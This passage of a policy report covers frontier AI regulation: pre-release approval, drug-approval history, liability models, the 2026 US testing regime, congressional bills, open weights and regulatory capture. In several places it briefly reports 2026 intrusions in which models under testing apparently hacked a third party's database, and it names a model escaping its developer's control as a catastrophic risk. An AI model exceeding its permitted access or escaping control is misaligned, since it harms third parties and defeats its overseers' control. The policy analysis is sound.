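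This works only if courts treat the rule as a minimum. If the lenient courts excused any developer that spent the required $10 million, the chance of losing at that level of spending would stay at 30%, and the developer would spend no more than before. If Congress made compliance a complete defense, the developer would have no reason to spend more than the required amount, whatever it knew about the danger.

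## Government approval before a model is released

Liability, insurance and most safety standards let the developer decide when to release a model, but pre-release approval gives that decision to the government. The government can then block a dangerous model before it hurts anyone, even if the developer is overconfident or couldn't pay for the harm. But officials can also block a safe model by mistake, keeping it from everyone who would have used it.

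### What happens to an application

Before selling a newly trained model, a developer would send the agency its own test results. Reviewers would also need to use the model themselves, because even an honest report can be wrong. They would want to test it with and without its safeguards, since criminals will try to get around those safeguards.

The agency would also need a rule for updates. A drug stays the same molecule after approval, but a developer can retrain a model or loosen its safeguards within a week. Requiring approval for every change would delay urgent fixes, while requiring it for none would let a developer win approval for a cautious version and then make it less cautious.

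The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models since the Biden administration, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch, because there are only about five frontier developers.

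Who has to prove what matters more than the threshold for refusal. Under a true approval rule, the developer must show that its model is safe enough, so the model stays off the market if nobody is sure. Under a veto, the developer can release the model unless the government shows that it is dangerous. Anthropic has drafted a veto bill, which would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026). Anthropic hasn't published the full draft, and Neely expects its definitions and its burden of proof to matter more than those numbers. Officials who had serious doubts about a model but no proof would probably fail to block it.

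In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a weaker rule, under which federal evaluations would be compulsory before release but regulators wouldn't decide whether a developer may deploy a model, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology criticized a plan of this kind because it let developers release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. Under such a plan, an understaffed agency would do little to delay releases.

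American drug law once had a similar deadline. Under a 1938 statute, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey kept rejecting the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until news arrived from Europe that the drug caused birth defects. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and also required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Kelsey's persistence had made up for a weak rule, but a frontier AI developer would probably be more willing to sue a reviewer who did the same.

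Developers also need a fast appeal, because a model may be out of date by the time an ordinary lawsuit ends. The Constitution might require one. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censor must quickly either license a film or go to court and prove that the film should be banned. Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. If it does, a law like Anthropic's draft, which makes the government persuade a judge, would be easier to defend than one that lets an agency refuse approval by itself.

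### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can approve a dangerous model or block a safe one. Let *q* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *D* the harm it would do if it were, and *B* the benefit it would bring if it weren't. Approval is the better choice when

*q* × *D* < (1 − *q*) × *B*,

which is the same as *q* < *B* / (*B* + *D*). For a model that would bring $5 billion in benefits or do $1 trillion of harm, the cutoff is about 0.5%.

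Testing helps the regulator tell dangerous models from safe ones. Suppose 1% of models are dangerous. Without a test, the regulator should refuse them all. Now suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models but also flags 10% of safe ones. Of 1,000 models, 10 are dangerous, and the test flags 8 of those and 99 safe ones. Only 2 of the 893 models that pass are dangerous, or 0.22%, so the regulator can approve all 893. It still approves 2 dangerous models and blocks 99 safe ones.

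But an official may not weigh the two mistakes equally. Everyone will know who approved a model that causes a disaster, while patients will never know that a safe model she blocked would have helped researchers find a cure. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, complained that Congress had held countless hearings to criticize the approval of drugs but none, as far as he could find, about a failure to approve one. If an official gives lost benefits only a tenth of their real weight, her cutoff falls to about 0.05%, and she would refuse even the models that passed the test.

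If the $5 billion model would be useful for about a year before something better replaced it, a 30-day review also costs roughly $400 million in lost benefits. The review is worth that if it lowers the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by more than 0.04 percentage points, but not if reviewers learn nothing.

### What happened with drugs

Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) is the classic case against strict approval. Peltzman, an economist, used trends from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without that year's law. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. He found little sign that the drugs introduced after the law were better, and concluded that the law cost patients about as much as a 5–10% tax on medicines.

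Critics doubted that the law had caused the whole fall. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared the United States with Britain, which had no comparable requirement to prove that drugs worked. Between the early and late 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Drug discovery was getting harder in both countries, though the American rules seem to have added to the difficulty.

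Peltzman's finding about quality also looks weaker now. He thought the market had mostly dealt with useless drugs before 1962, because doctors stopped prescribing what didn't work. But the government reviewed about 3,400 products introduced between 1938 and 1962 and judged more than 1,000 ineffective. Peter Temin argued in *Taking Your Medicine* (1980) that doctors often prescribed out of habit and were poor judges of whether a drug worked.

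A later reform gives a more direct comparison of the two mistakes. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs that the agency approved in this period and later withdrew caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years. By that estimate, the FDA had been too slow before the reform.

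Deadlines for drug reviews may also have caused safety problems. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, an AI agency that has to decide within 30 days should expect to make more poor decisions just before the deadline.

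The drug evidence suggests that requiring approval reduces innovation and that hiring more reviewers lessens this effect. But it is a poor guide to how cautious an AI regulator should be. A useless drug mainly hurts the people who take it, so the market has some chance of correcting the mistake, while a model can hurt people who have never used it. A bad drug also harms patients one at a time, so the agency can withdraw it when reports come in, but a model that helps someone release a virus might do all its damage before any report arrives.

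A few rich frontier developers would also complain more effectively about a refusal than patients who don't know what they are missing, so an AI regulator might fear wrong refusals more than the FDA did.

### When the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk

A government worried about wrongly refusing approval could instead let developers decide whether to release a model and charge them for the harm it causes. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) explain why this can fail. In their model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone at once or try it on a limited group first. The trial may reveal how harmful the system is, and the developer then decides whether to release it widely or withdraw it.

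Each use of the model is worth *v* to the user and does some harm *e* to every other person, including the developer. If there are *N* people besides the developer, society should want a wide release when the expected total harm per use is less than its value:

(*N* + 1) × E[*e*] < *v*.

An unregulated developer counts only the harm it suffers itself, so it releases the model whenever E[*e*] < *v*. When *N* is in the millions, this test is much easier to pass than one that counts the harm to everyone.

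Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm to the other *N* people, so its test looks the same as society's, but it uses its own estimate of the expected harm, E[*e*]. Suppose a model would bring $5 billion in benefits. The regulator thinks it has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, for an expected harm of $10 billion. The developer thinks the chance is 0.1%, so it expects to pay $1 billion and releases the model, even if it is rich enough to pay every victim in full. Guerreiro and colleagues find that charging for realized harm gives the right result only if the developer and the regulator have the same beliefs.

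#### Charging for expected harm

The government could instead charge the developer before release, based on the regulator's estimate of the harm. A developer facing a $10 billion charge for a model worth $5 billion won't release it, however safe it thinks the model is. A charge can therefore work for the final release decision, although one that takes all the revenue has the same effect as a ban.

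The trial is harder to price. A larger trial is more likely to reveal the harm but exposes more people to it. If a trial with *κ* users is certain to be informative, the best size for an uncertain model is

*κ* × (*α* × *Λ* × *N* / *κ*)^(1/(1 − *α*)),

up to a maximum of *κ*. Here *α* measures how the chance of learning something grows with the size of the trial, and *Λ* is the expected benefit of learning divided by the cost of adding one more user. An optimistic developer thinks trial users are in little danger and expects good news, so its *Λ* is too high. If *α* is one half, a developer whose *Λ* is twice the regulator's wants a trial four times as large.

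A charge on each trial user could shrink the trial to the right size, but the right charge depends on how optimistic the developer is. The regulator can't observe this optimism, and the developer can lower its bill by pretending to be more pessimistic than it is. If the regulator sets the same rate for all developers, the most optimistic will run trials that are too large and the more cautious will run trials that are too small.

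Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator set a maximum size for the trial, look at the results, and then either approve the model or order the developer to withdraw it. In their analysis, every developer wants at least as large a trial as the regulator does, so they all choose the maximum, and the regulator doesn't need to know what they believe. This policy also works when a developer can't pay for all the harm. If charges can't exceed the developer's revenue, charging for realized harm fails at both stages, and charging for expected harm fails at the trial.

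#### Required testing with liability

A 2023 version of the paper instead favored combining required testing with liability for harm. It found that this came close to the best possible result when testing was cheap, even if the developer couldn't pay for all the harm it caused. The 2025 version is less favorable to liability because it emphasizes disagreement about the risk.

In the newer model, required testing can set the size of the trial, but liability leaves the final decision to the developer. If the results brought both sides to the same estimate of the risk, liability would be enough for a developer that could pay the damages. But suppose that, in the example, the trial leaves the regulator's estimate at 1% and raises the developer's only to 0.2%. The developer expects to pay $2 billion and still releases the model. So the case for approval is strongest for dangers that the two sides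 would still disagree about after a trial, which probably include the worst ones.

#### Whose estimate counts

Approval comes out best in this model partly because Guerreiro and colleagues evaluate every outcome using the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's figure of 0.1% was correct, blocking the release would lose about $4 billion in net benefits, yet it would still count as the best result in the model. They also assume that developers are never more pessimistic than society. Trout's point about overconfidence suggests that this assumption is reasonable on average, but it gives no reason to think that a particular official knows better than a particular developer.

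The model also assumes that withdrawing an algorithm ends its harm, and that harm during the trial is proportional to the number of users. The intrusions of 2026 happened with no users, while developers were testing for the kind of danger an approval agency would want them to look for. An agency that requires more testing would have to make sure the tests were safe.

### American approvals in 2026

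The United States started something close to pre-release approval in 2026 without passing a law. In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI announced new testing agreements but had to take the announcement down while the White House worked on an executive order.

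President Trump signed the order on June 2. It gave CAISI no role. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model was a "covered frontier model". Participating developers would give the government access to these models up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". Officials had planned on 90 days, and the shorter period helped calm the industry, according to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*.

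The 30-day limit was weaker than it sounded. Just Security points out that it covered the period before a model's release to trusted partners, not the whole period before its public release. The order didn't define "trusted partner" or specify how long the partners could have the model before the public did. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* adds that the agencies would help choose the partners.

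Participation was voluntary. The order said that nothing in its section on frontier models authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). According to Just Security, the administration would have needed a statute to create such a requirement lawfully, and the order cited none.

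On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Claude Mythos 5. A public website cannot easily distinguish citizens from foreigners, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. They returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

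Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, asked whether the government had singled out Anthropic or would treat other developers the same way. OpenAI's experience soon suggested that others would be treated similarly. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and it had to tell the government who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad release.

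The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline, but it didn't publish the document, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

#### Speed

These decisions were faster than the FDA's reviews of new drugs, which usually take many months. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days between its limited launch and the reported clearance. Delays this short would probably do little damage by themselves, though Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals.

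It is much harder to tell whether the decisions were good. The Center for American Progress says the administration acted in near-total secrecy, so outsiders can't judge whether officials found a danger and had the companies fix it, or looked for two weeks and found nothing. The quick clearance of GPT-5.6 also doesn't fit the theory that officials' greatest fear is always approving a dangerous model. An administration that wants its country's companies to lead the world has a reason to approve their products.

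#### Legal basis

Congress wrote export controls to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, not to decide which products Americans can safely use. Anthropic also had little chance to appeal, because the main export control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency in court. The request to OpenAI was even less formal, and OpenAI could have refused it, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

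A lasting approval system would almost certainly need a new statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency makes decisions of vast economic and political significance, and control over every frontier release is likely to qualify. The Center for American Progress accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, and thinks Congress may need to give the president temporary power to restrict models. It argues that this power should come with compulsory disclosure and court review, because otherwise a president could approve a favored company's model and hold back a rival's.

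#### Predictability

A developer can plan for a strict rule if it knows the rule. For example, it might start a required test two months early or remove a capability that would lead the government to refuse approval. In June 2026 developers didn't know which capabilities would lead to a restriction or what would get a restriction lifted. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called it an "almost vibes-based system" in comments to Politico that PYMNTS relayed. Khan blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so hadn't hired the experts they needed.

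This uncertainty annoys the companies and also makes the review less effective at improving safety. If a developer doesn't know which precautions would win approval, the prospect of a review gives it little reason to take any particular one. It makes some sense to keep the details of a hacking test secret, because a developer could train its model to do badly on it, but secrecy about the deadlines and the grounds for refusal is much harder to defend.

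### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Two proposals in Congress would replace this improvised system with a statute. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, have written a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

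| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Who may block a model | The government, whose approval a developer needs before release | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Internal use | None reported; approval applies to release | Testing before internal use as well as before release |
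| Liability | None reported | Developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |
| Limits on growing capabilities | None | CAISI could limit how fast capabilities, or the inputs to developing them, grow |
| When it starts | No delay reported | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

MONITOR comes closer to a true license, and Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. It would at least supply the statute that was missing in June. However, the government would rely on verifiers to judge how dangerous a model is. In the September essay *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. Independence will be difficult to achieve if developers choose and pay their verifiers, as under the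 July version of the FRONTIER Act.

SAFE would avoid that conflict by having government staff test models against standards the government sets. Developers would face civil penalties for violations (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But government evaluators who work inside one company for years may come to share its views.

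#### Models inside the company

A rule that applies only to public releases would not have helped prevent the 2026 intrusions. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups urged the Senate to require outside examination of models before both internal and external deployment. SAFE includes this requirement. It might not have prevented the intrusions either, because the models were still being tested and were not yet doing the company's work. But an outside evaluator present during the tests might have asked whether the test system was really offline.

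SAFE's liability rule would help the owner of the hacked database more directly. The owner could point out that the model had acted against a third party and that nobody at Anthropic had intended it to. The owner wouldn't need to argue that testing is abnormally dangerous or that an unreleased model is a product. Whether the owner could recover purely financial losses would depend on the rule's final text.

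Another weakness of approval is that it comes after the developer has built the model. If a company uses its best model to develop a better one, reviewers may spend a month on a model it has already surpassed. SAFE would address this by letting CAISI set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Enforcing a limit on capabilities would require a reliable way to measure them, which nobody has. CAISI could more easily limit inputs such as computing power, but developers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount.

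#### Eighteen months

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the current bills, but they see the 18-month delay before most of it takes effect as its biggest problem. If Congress passed it in July 2027, most of it wouldn't apply until January 2029. By comparison, OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 in less than five months in 2026.

The delay would give CAISI time to write standards and hire evaluators for every frontier developer. Khan's complaint about June was that nobody had done this kind of preparation. In the meantime, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders, which Jacobs says are for a "serious and immediate danger", but would have to decide when to use them without the evaluators or the standards. For a year and a half, the system would be much like the one in 2026, with the important difference that Congress had authorized it. Starting compulsory testing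 earlier, before the full standards were ready, would give the Secretary some test results on which to base those decisions.

### Whether approval would end open-weight releases

Some of the strongest opposition to approval comes from people who want developers to keep publishing their models' weights. In July 2026, as the administration considered limits on open-weight models, Nvidia organized an open letter opposing the limits. OpenAI and Google signed a few days after it came out, but Anthropic didn't. Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt argued that Anthropic claimed to oppose a ban on open-weight models while wanting to "ban everything that makes them good".

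Requiring approval could amount to a ban on releasing open weights, even if the law never mentions them. Regulators will ask whether a developer can monitor how people use a model and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable in June because the model ran on computers it controlled. If people had already downloaded the weights, the export controls would have come too late. Officials who fear approving a dangerous model will be more afraid when they can't reverse the decision, so they may refuse every open release near the frontier. Independent researchers and small companies would then lose models they can study and modify freely.

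One reply is to let developers release models in stages. A company could first sell access to a model running on its own computers, as in Guerreiro and colleagues' trial, and publish the weights several months later if nothing serious had happened. That would delay open releases without ending them. Staged release would also provide better evidence than a laboratory test, although a few months of use with safeguards reveals little about what people will do after removing them.

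Regulators can also ask how much danger a release would add. If anyone can already download a Chinese model that is just as good at hacking, blocking an American one protects almost nobody. This is a good reason to approve many open releases, but it also shows a limit of national approval, since an American agency can't recall a file that a foreign company has put on the internet.

Approval would also be hard to apply to modified versions of open models. Thousands of people retrain these models, often as a hobby, and few could afford an application. A sensible law would exempt these people and have regulators judge the original model on the assumption that somebody will remove its safeguards. Most open models are weak enough to pass that test easily. The most capable ones might not pass, and the objectors are right that requiring approval would probably end open releases of those models,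 at least until defenses against misuse improved.

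## How companies and governments can bend regulation to their own ends

An agency that can block a frontier model controls something worth billions of dollars, so companies and politicians both have reason to influence it. In *regulatory capture*, regulation comes to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. This is an old objection to regulation, and AI companies have made it easy to raise by spending heavily on politics and drafting bills about themselves. Politicians can also misuse the rules to reward companies they like and punish ones they don't.

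### Why a few companies can beat the public

In his classic paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because the state can pay them subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and stop prices from falling. He noted, for example, that the agency regulating American airlines hadn't let a single new company onto the main routes since 1938.

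The public puts up with this because each person loses so little. Suppose a rule that keeps newcomers out of AI costs the public $1.25 billion a year, and five established companies gain $1 billion of that. Each company gains $200 million, enough to pay for many lobbyists. Each of 250 million American adults loses $5, so hardly anyone will spend hours reading a bill to avoid the loss.

Stigler tested his theory on state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. Farmers wanted to use heavy trucks, while railroads wanted low limits because trucks were taking their freight. He found that limits were higher in states with more farm trucks, and in states where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. States with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, so the public interest had some influence too.

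Regulatory capture can make a safety rule too strict or too weak. A developer with many lawyers might support a rule that only large companies can afford to follow, while a developer in a hurry might prefer one that requires very little. Knowing that an AI law is captured is therefore not enough to decide whether to loosen or tighten it.

### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* cites *Financial Times* figures showing that, in the first half of the year, OpenAI nearly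 doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million. Google and Microsoft spent roughly $6.5 million and $5 million over the same period, about as much as in earlier years.

These are small sums for the companies. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 would have paid for its half-year of lobbying in about 90 minutes.

Election spending is much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors ahead of the midterms. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, and to groups that don't disclose their donors. The Center campaigns against this kind of spending. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest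 general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The industry was divided. A network called Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are among its largest donors. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, also reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million.

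The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress in a Democratic primary. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost despite the higher spending on his side, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman of OpenAI had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

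The super PACs' spending may be working in ways that don't show up in election results. Sledge found shortly before the election that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats, which is a reasonable way to gain goodwill with likely winners even though it rarely changes who wins. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016) describes an experiment in which an advocacy group asked congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials were available three to four times as often when the group said the attendees were donors.

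The money could also discourage legislators from proposing strict rules. A legislator who has seen an industry network spend $8.1 million against the co-author of a safety law may decide to work on other issues.

The split between the companies gives the public some protection that Stigler's simple account leaves out, because each camp has a reason to expose what the other wants. But both camps depend on AI money, and third parties, such as the owner of a hacked database, have no super PAC. Where the developers agree, third parties have to rely on advocacy groups with much less to spend.

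### Drafting, knowledge and jobs

Companies can also shape a law by helping to write it. The conservative columnist Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that big companies don't need to capture AI regulation because they originated it. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed, partly on the grounds that it would formalize what leading developers already did. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across the states, where the strongest bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

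Capture would produce this pattern, but so would caution, since a legislator who knows little about AI might reasonably start with practices that companies have already shown to be workable.

Regulators still lack knowledge after a law passes, because most of what anyone knows about a frontier model is inside the company that built it. In *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, the political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that the more complex an industry is, the more its regulator has to depend on it for information. An official who spends her days with a developer's engineers, using the developer's tests, may come to see the risks as they do, without any bribery or bad faith.

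Hopes of a better-paid job might also influence an official. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But an official can also impress a future employer by being tough. A 2015 study of Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers, by Ed deHaan and colleagues, mostly found that those who later joined law firms defending companies had enforced the rules more aggressively. People already move between Silicon Valley and AI policy. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) describes David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, both Silicon Valley figures, as key architects of the Trump administration's AI agenda.

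#### Rules that only large companies can afford

Suppose a compulsory audit costs $10 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of OpenAI's reported 2025 revenue but 20% of the income of a startup with $50 million in revenue. A large developer might welcome the rule because it hurts smaller rivals more.

Europe's privacy law had an effect like this when it came into force in 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and the companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and analytics. Within a week of the law coming into force, websites had cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it lasted in advertising.

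Sacks has made a similar argument about AI, warning that safeguards for advanced systems could burden smaller companies and independent developers more than large ones (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026). But American frontier laws mostly exempt those smaller companies. The startup in the example is far below California's revenue threshold, so it would not need the audit. The argument is more persuasive against an approval rule that effectively stopped developers from releasing open weights, because many small companies build on models that others give away.

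### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

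The word "imminent" could matter more than the probability or size of the harm, because a judge might easily decide that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe in the next year isn't imminent.

Anthropic had published a more demanding plan four months earlier, the Advanced AI Framework, which it offered as a menu of options for governments (Anthropic, 2026). The table compares the framework with the draft, as described by Stanciuc and in Hashim's (2026) *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

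| | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can evaluate a model | Government standards for evaluators, and possibly licenses | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| How to avoid lenient evaluators | Options include government ratings, random assignment and a common fund to pay them | Developers may pay them if the payment doesn't depend on the result |
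| How the government can stop a model | Options range from temporary orders that lapse unless a court upholds them to lawsuits alone | The Commerce Department has to persuade a court, which gives its opinion no special weight |
| When federal law should override state law | Only if it is at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework | It overrides state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

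#### Anthropic's defense

When the draft leaked, an Anthropic spokesperson said it represented the framework's proposals and called them "sensible policies" (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*). Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, said that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework written as a bill, and that the draft didn't contain everything Anthropic would like to see become law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

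He defended the thresholds by saying that they were copied from California's law and that companies below them could still be liable. He said that a power to block models needs protection against abuse, but that the bar for using it shouldn't be so high that nobody ever does. He accepted that the language on state laws needed work. In December, according to EconoTimes, Amodei said that he hadn't read the text, that his team had gone beyond its task, and that the wording on state laws was too broad.

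Anthropic has sometimes opposed rules that would have protected it. According to Fortune (2026), in April it opposed an Illinois bill that it called a "get-out-of-jail-free card" on liability. The October draft also preserves victims' right to sue under ordinary state law, a right that a company trying only to protect itself would have had good reason to remove.

#### The critics' case

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft would require a judge to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm from leaving it available. Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so any improvement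 would need another act of Congress.

Mowshowitz rejects Cimino's comparison with workplace safety, where the government also goes to court in an emergency. He wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, because mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, Merchant (2026), who distrusts AI companies much more generally, accuses Anthropic of trying to write its own laws.

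The comparison with the framework is the most damaging evidence because it doesn't depend on guessing what a good AI law would contain. Nearly every difference between the draft and the framework makes the draft easier on developers. Some of the draft's choices, including requiring the government to sue, were among the framework's options. But the framework's condition for overriding state law was a federal law as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and the draft is weaker than that.

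### One federal law or fifty state ones

Under *preemption*, a federal law overrides state laws. Companies want it because complying with many different laws is expensive, and because a model is the same in Ohio as in California. Preemption can also make capture easier, because a company then has to persuade only one national regulator. Without it, a company that persuades California may still lose in New York. On the other hand, a small state may not have anyone who can tell when a lobbyist is wrong.

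Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered a different bargain in June 2026. Their discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have preempted state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but only for three years, and states could have kept their laws on how people use models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft included a catastrophe threshold much like Anthropic's and fines of up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general would have helped enforce the federal rules.

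The time limit is a sensible protection, since Congress would have to revisit the law to keep the states out for longer. But three years is a long time in AI, and the limit didn't satisfy critics. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the bill turned a floor on AI legislation into a ceiling.

Congress may be able to pass a federal law only if it preempts state laws. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Obernolte searched for months before finding a Democrat, Trahan, who would support a bill that overrode state laws. Trahan later moved toward the critics by dropping preemption of stronger state laws from her November version.

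### What happened at Boeing

Anthropic's draft and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would both have the government rely heavily on evaluators paid by the developer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it similarly lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing's own managers selected and supervised these employees.

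Boeing rushed to develop the 737 MAX because its rival Airbus had launched a more efficient plane. New engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. In the original design, MCAS could move the tail stabilizer by 0.6 degrees and needed two kinds of sensor reading. Boeing later changed it to move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, in response to a single sensor.

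The FAA officials deciding what pilots had to learn didn't know about the change and agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had a strong reason to keep training short, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two planes, and 346 people died.

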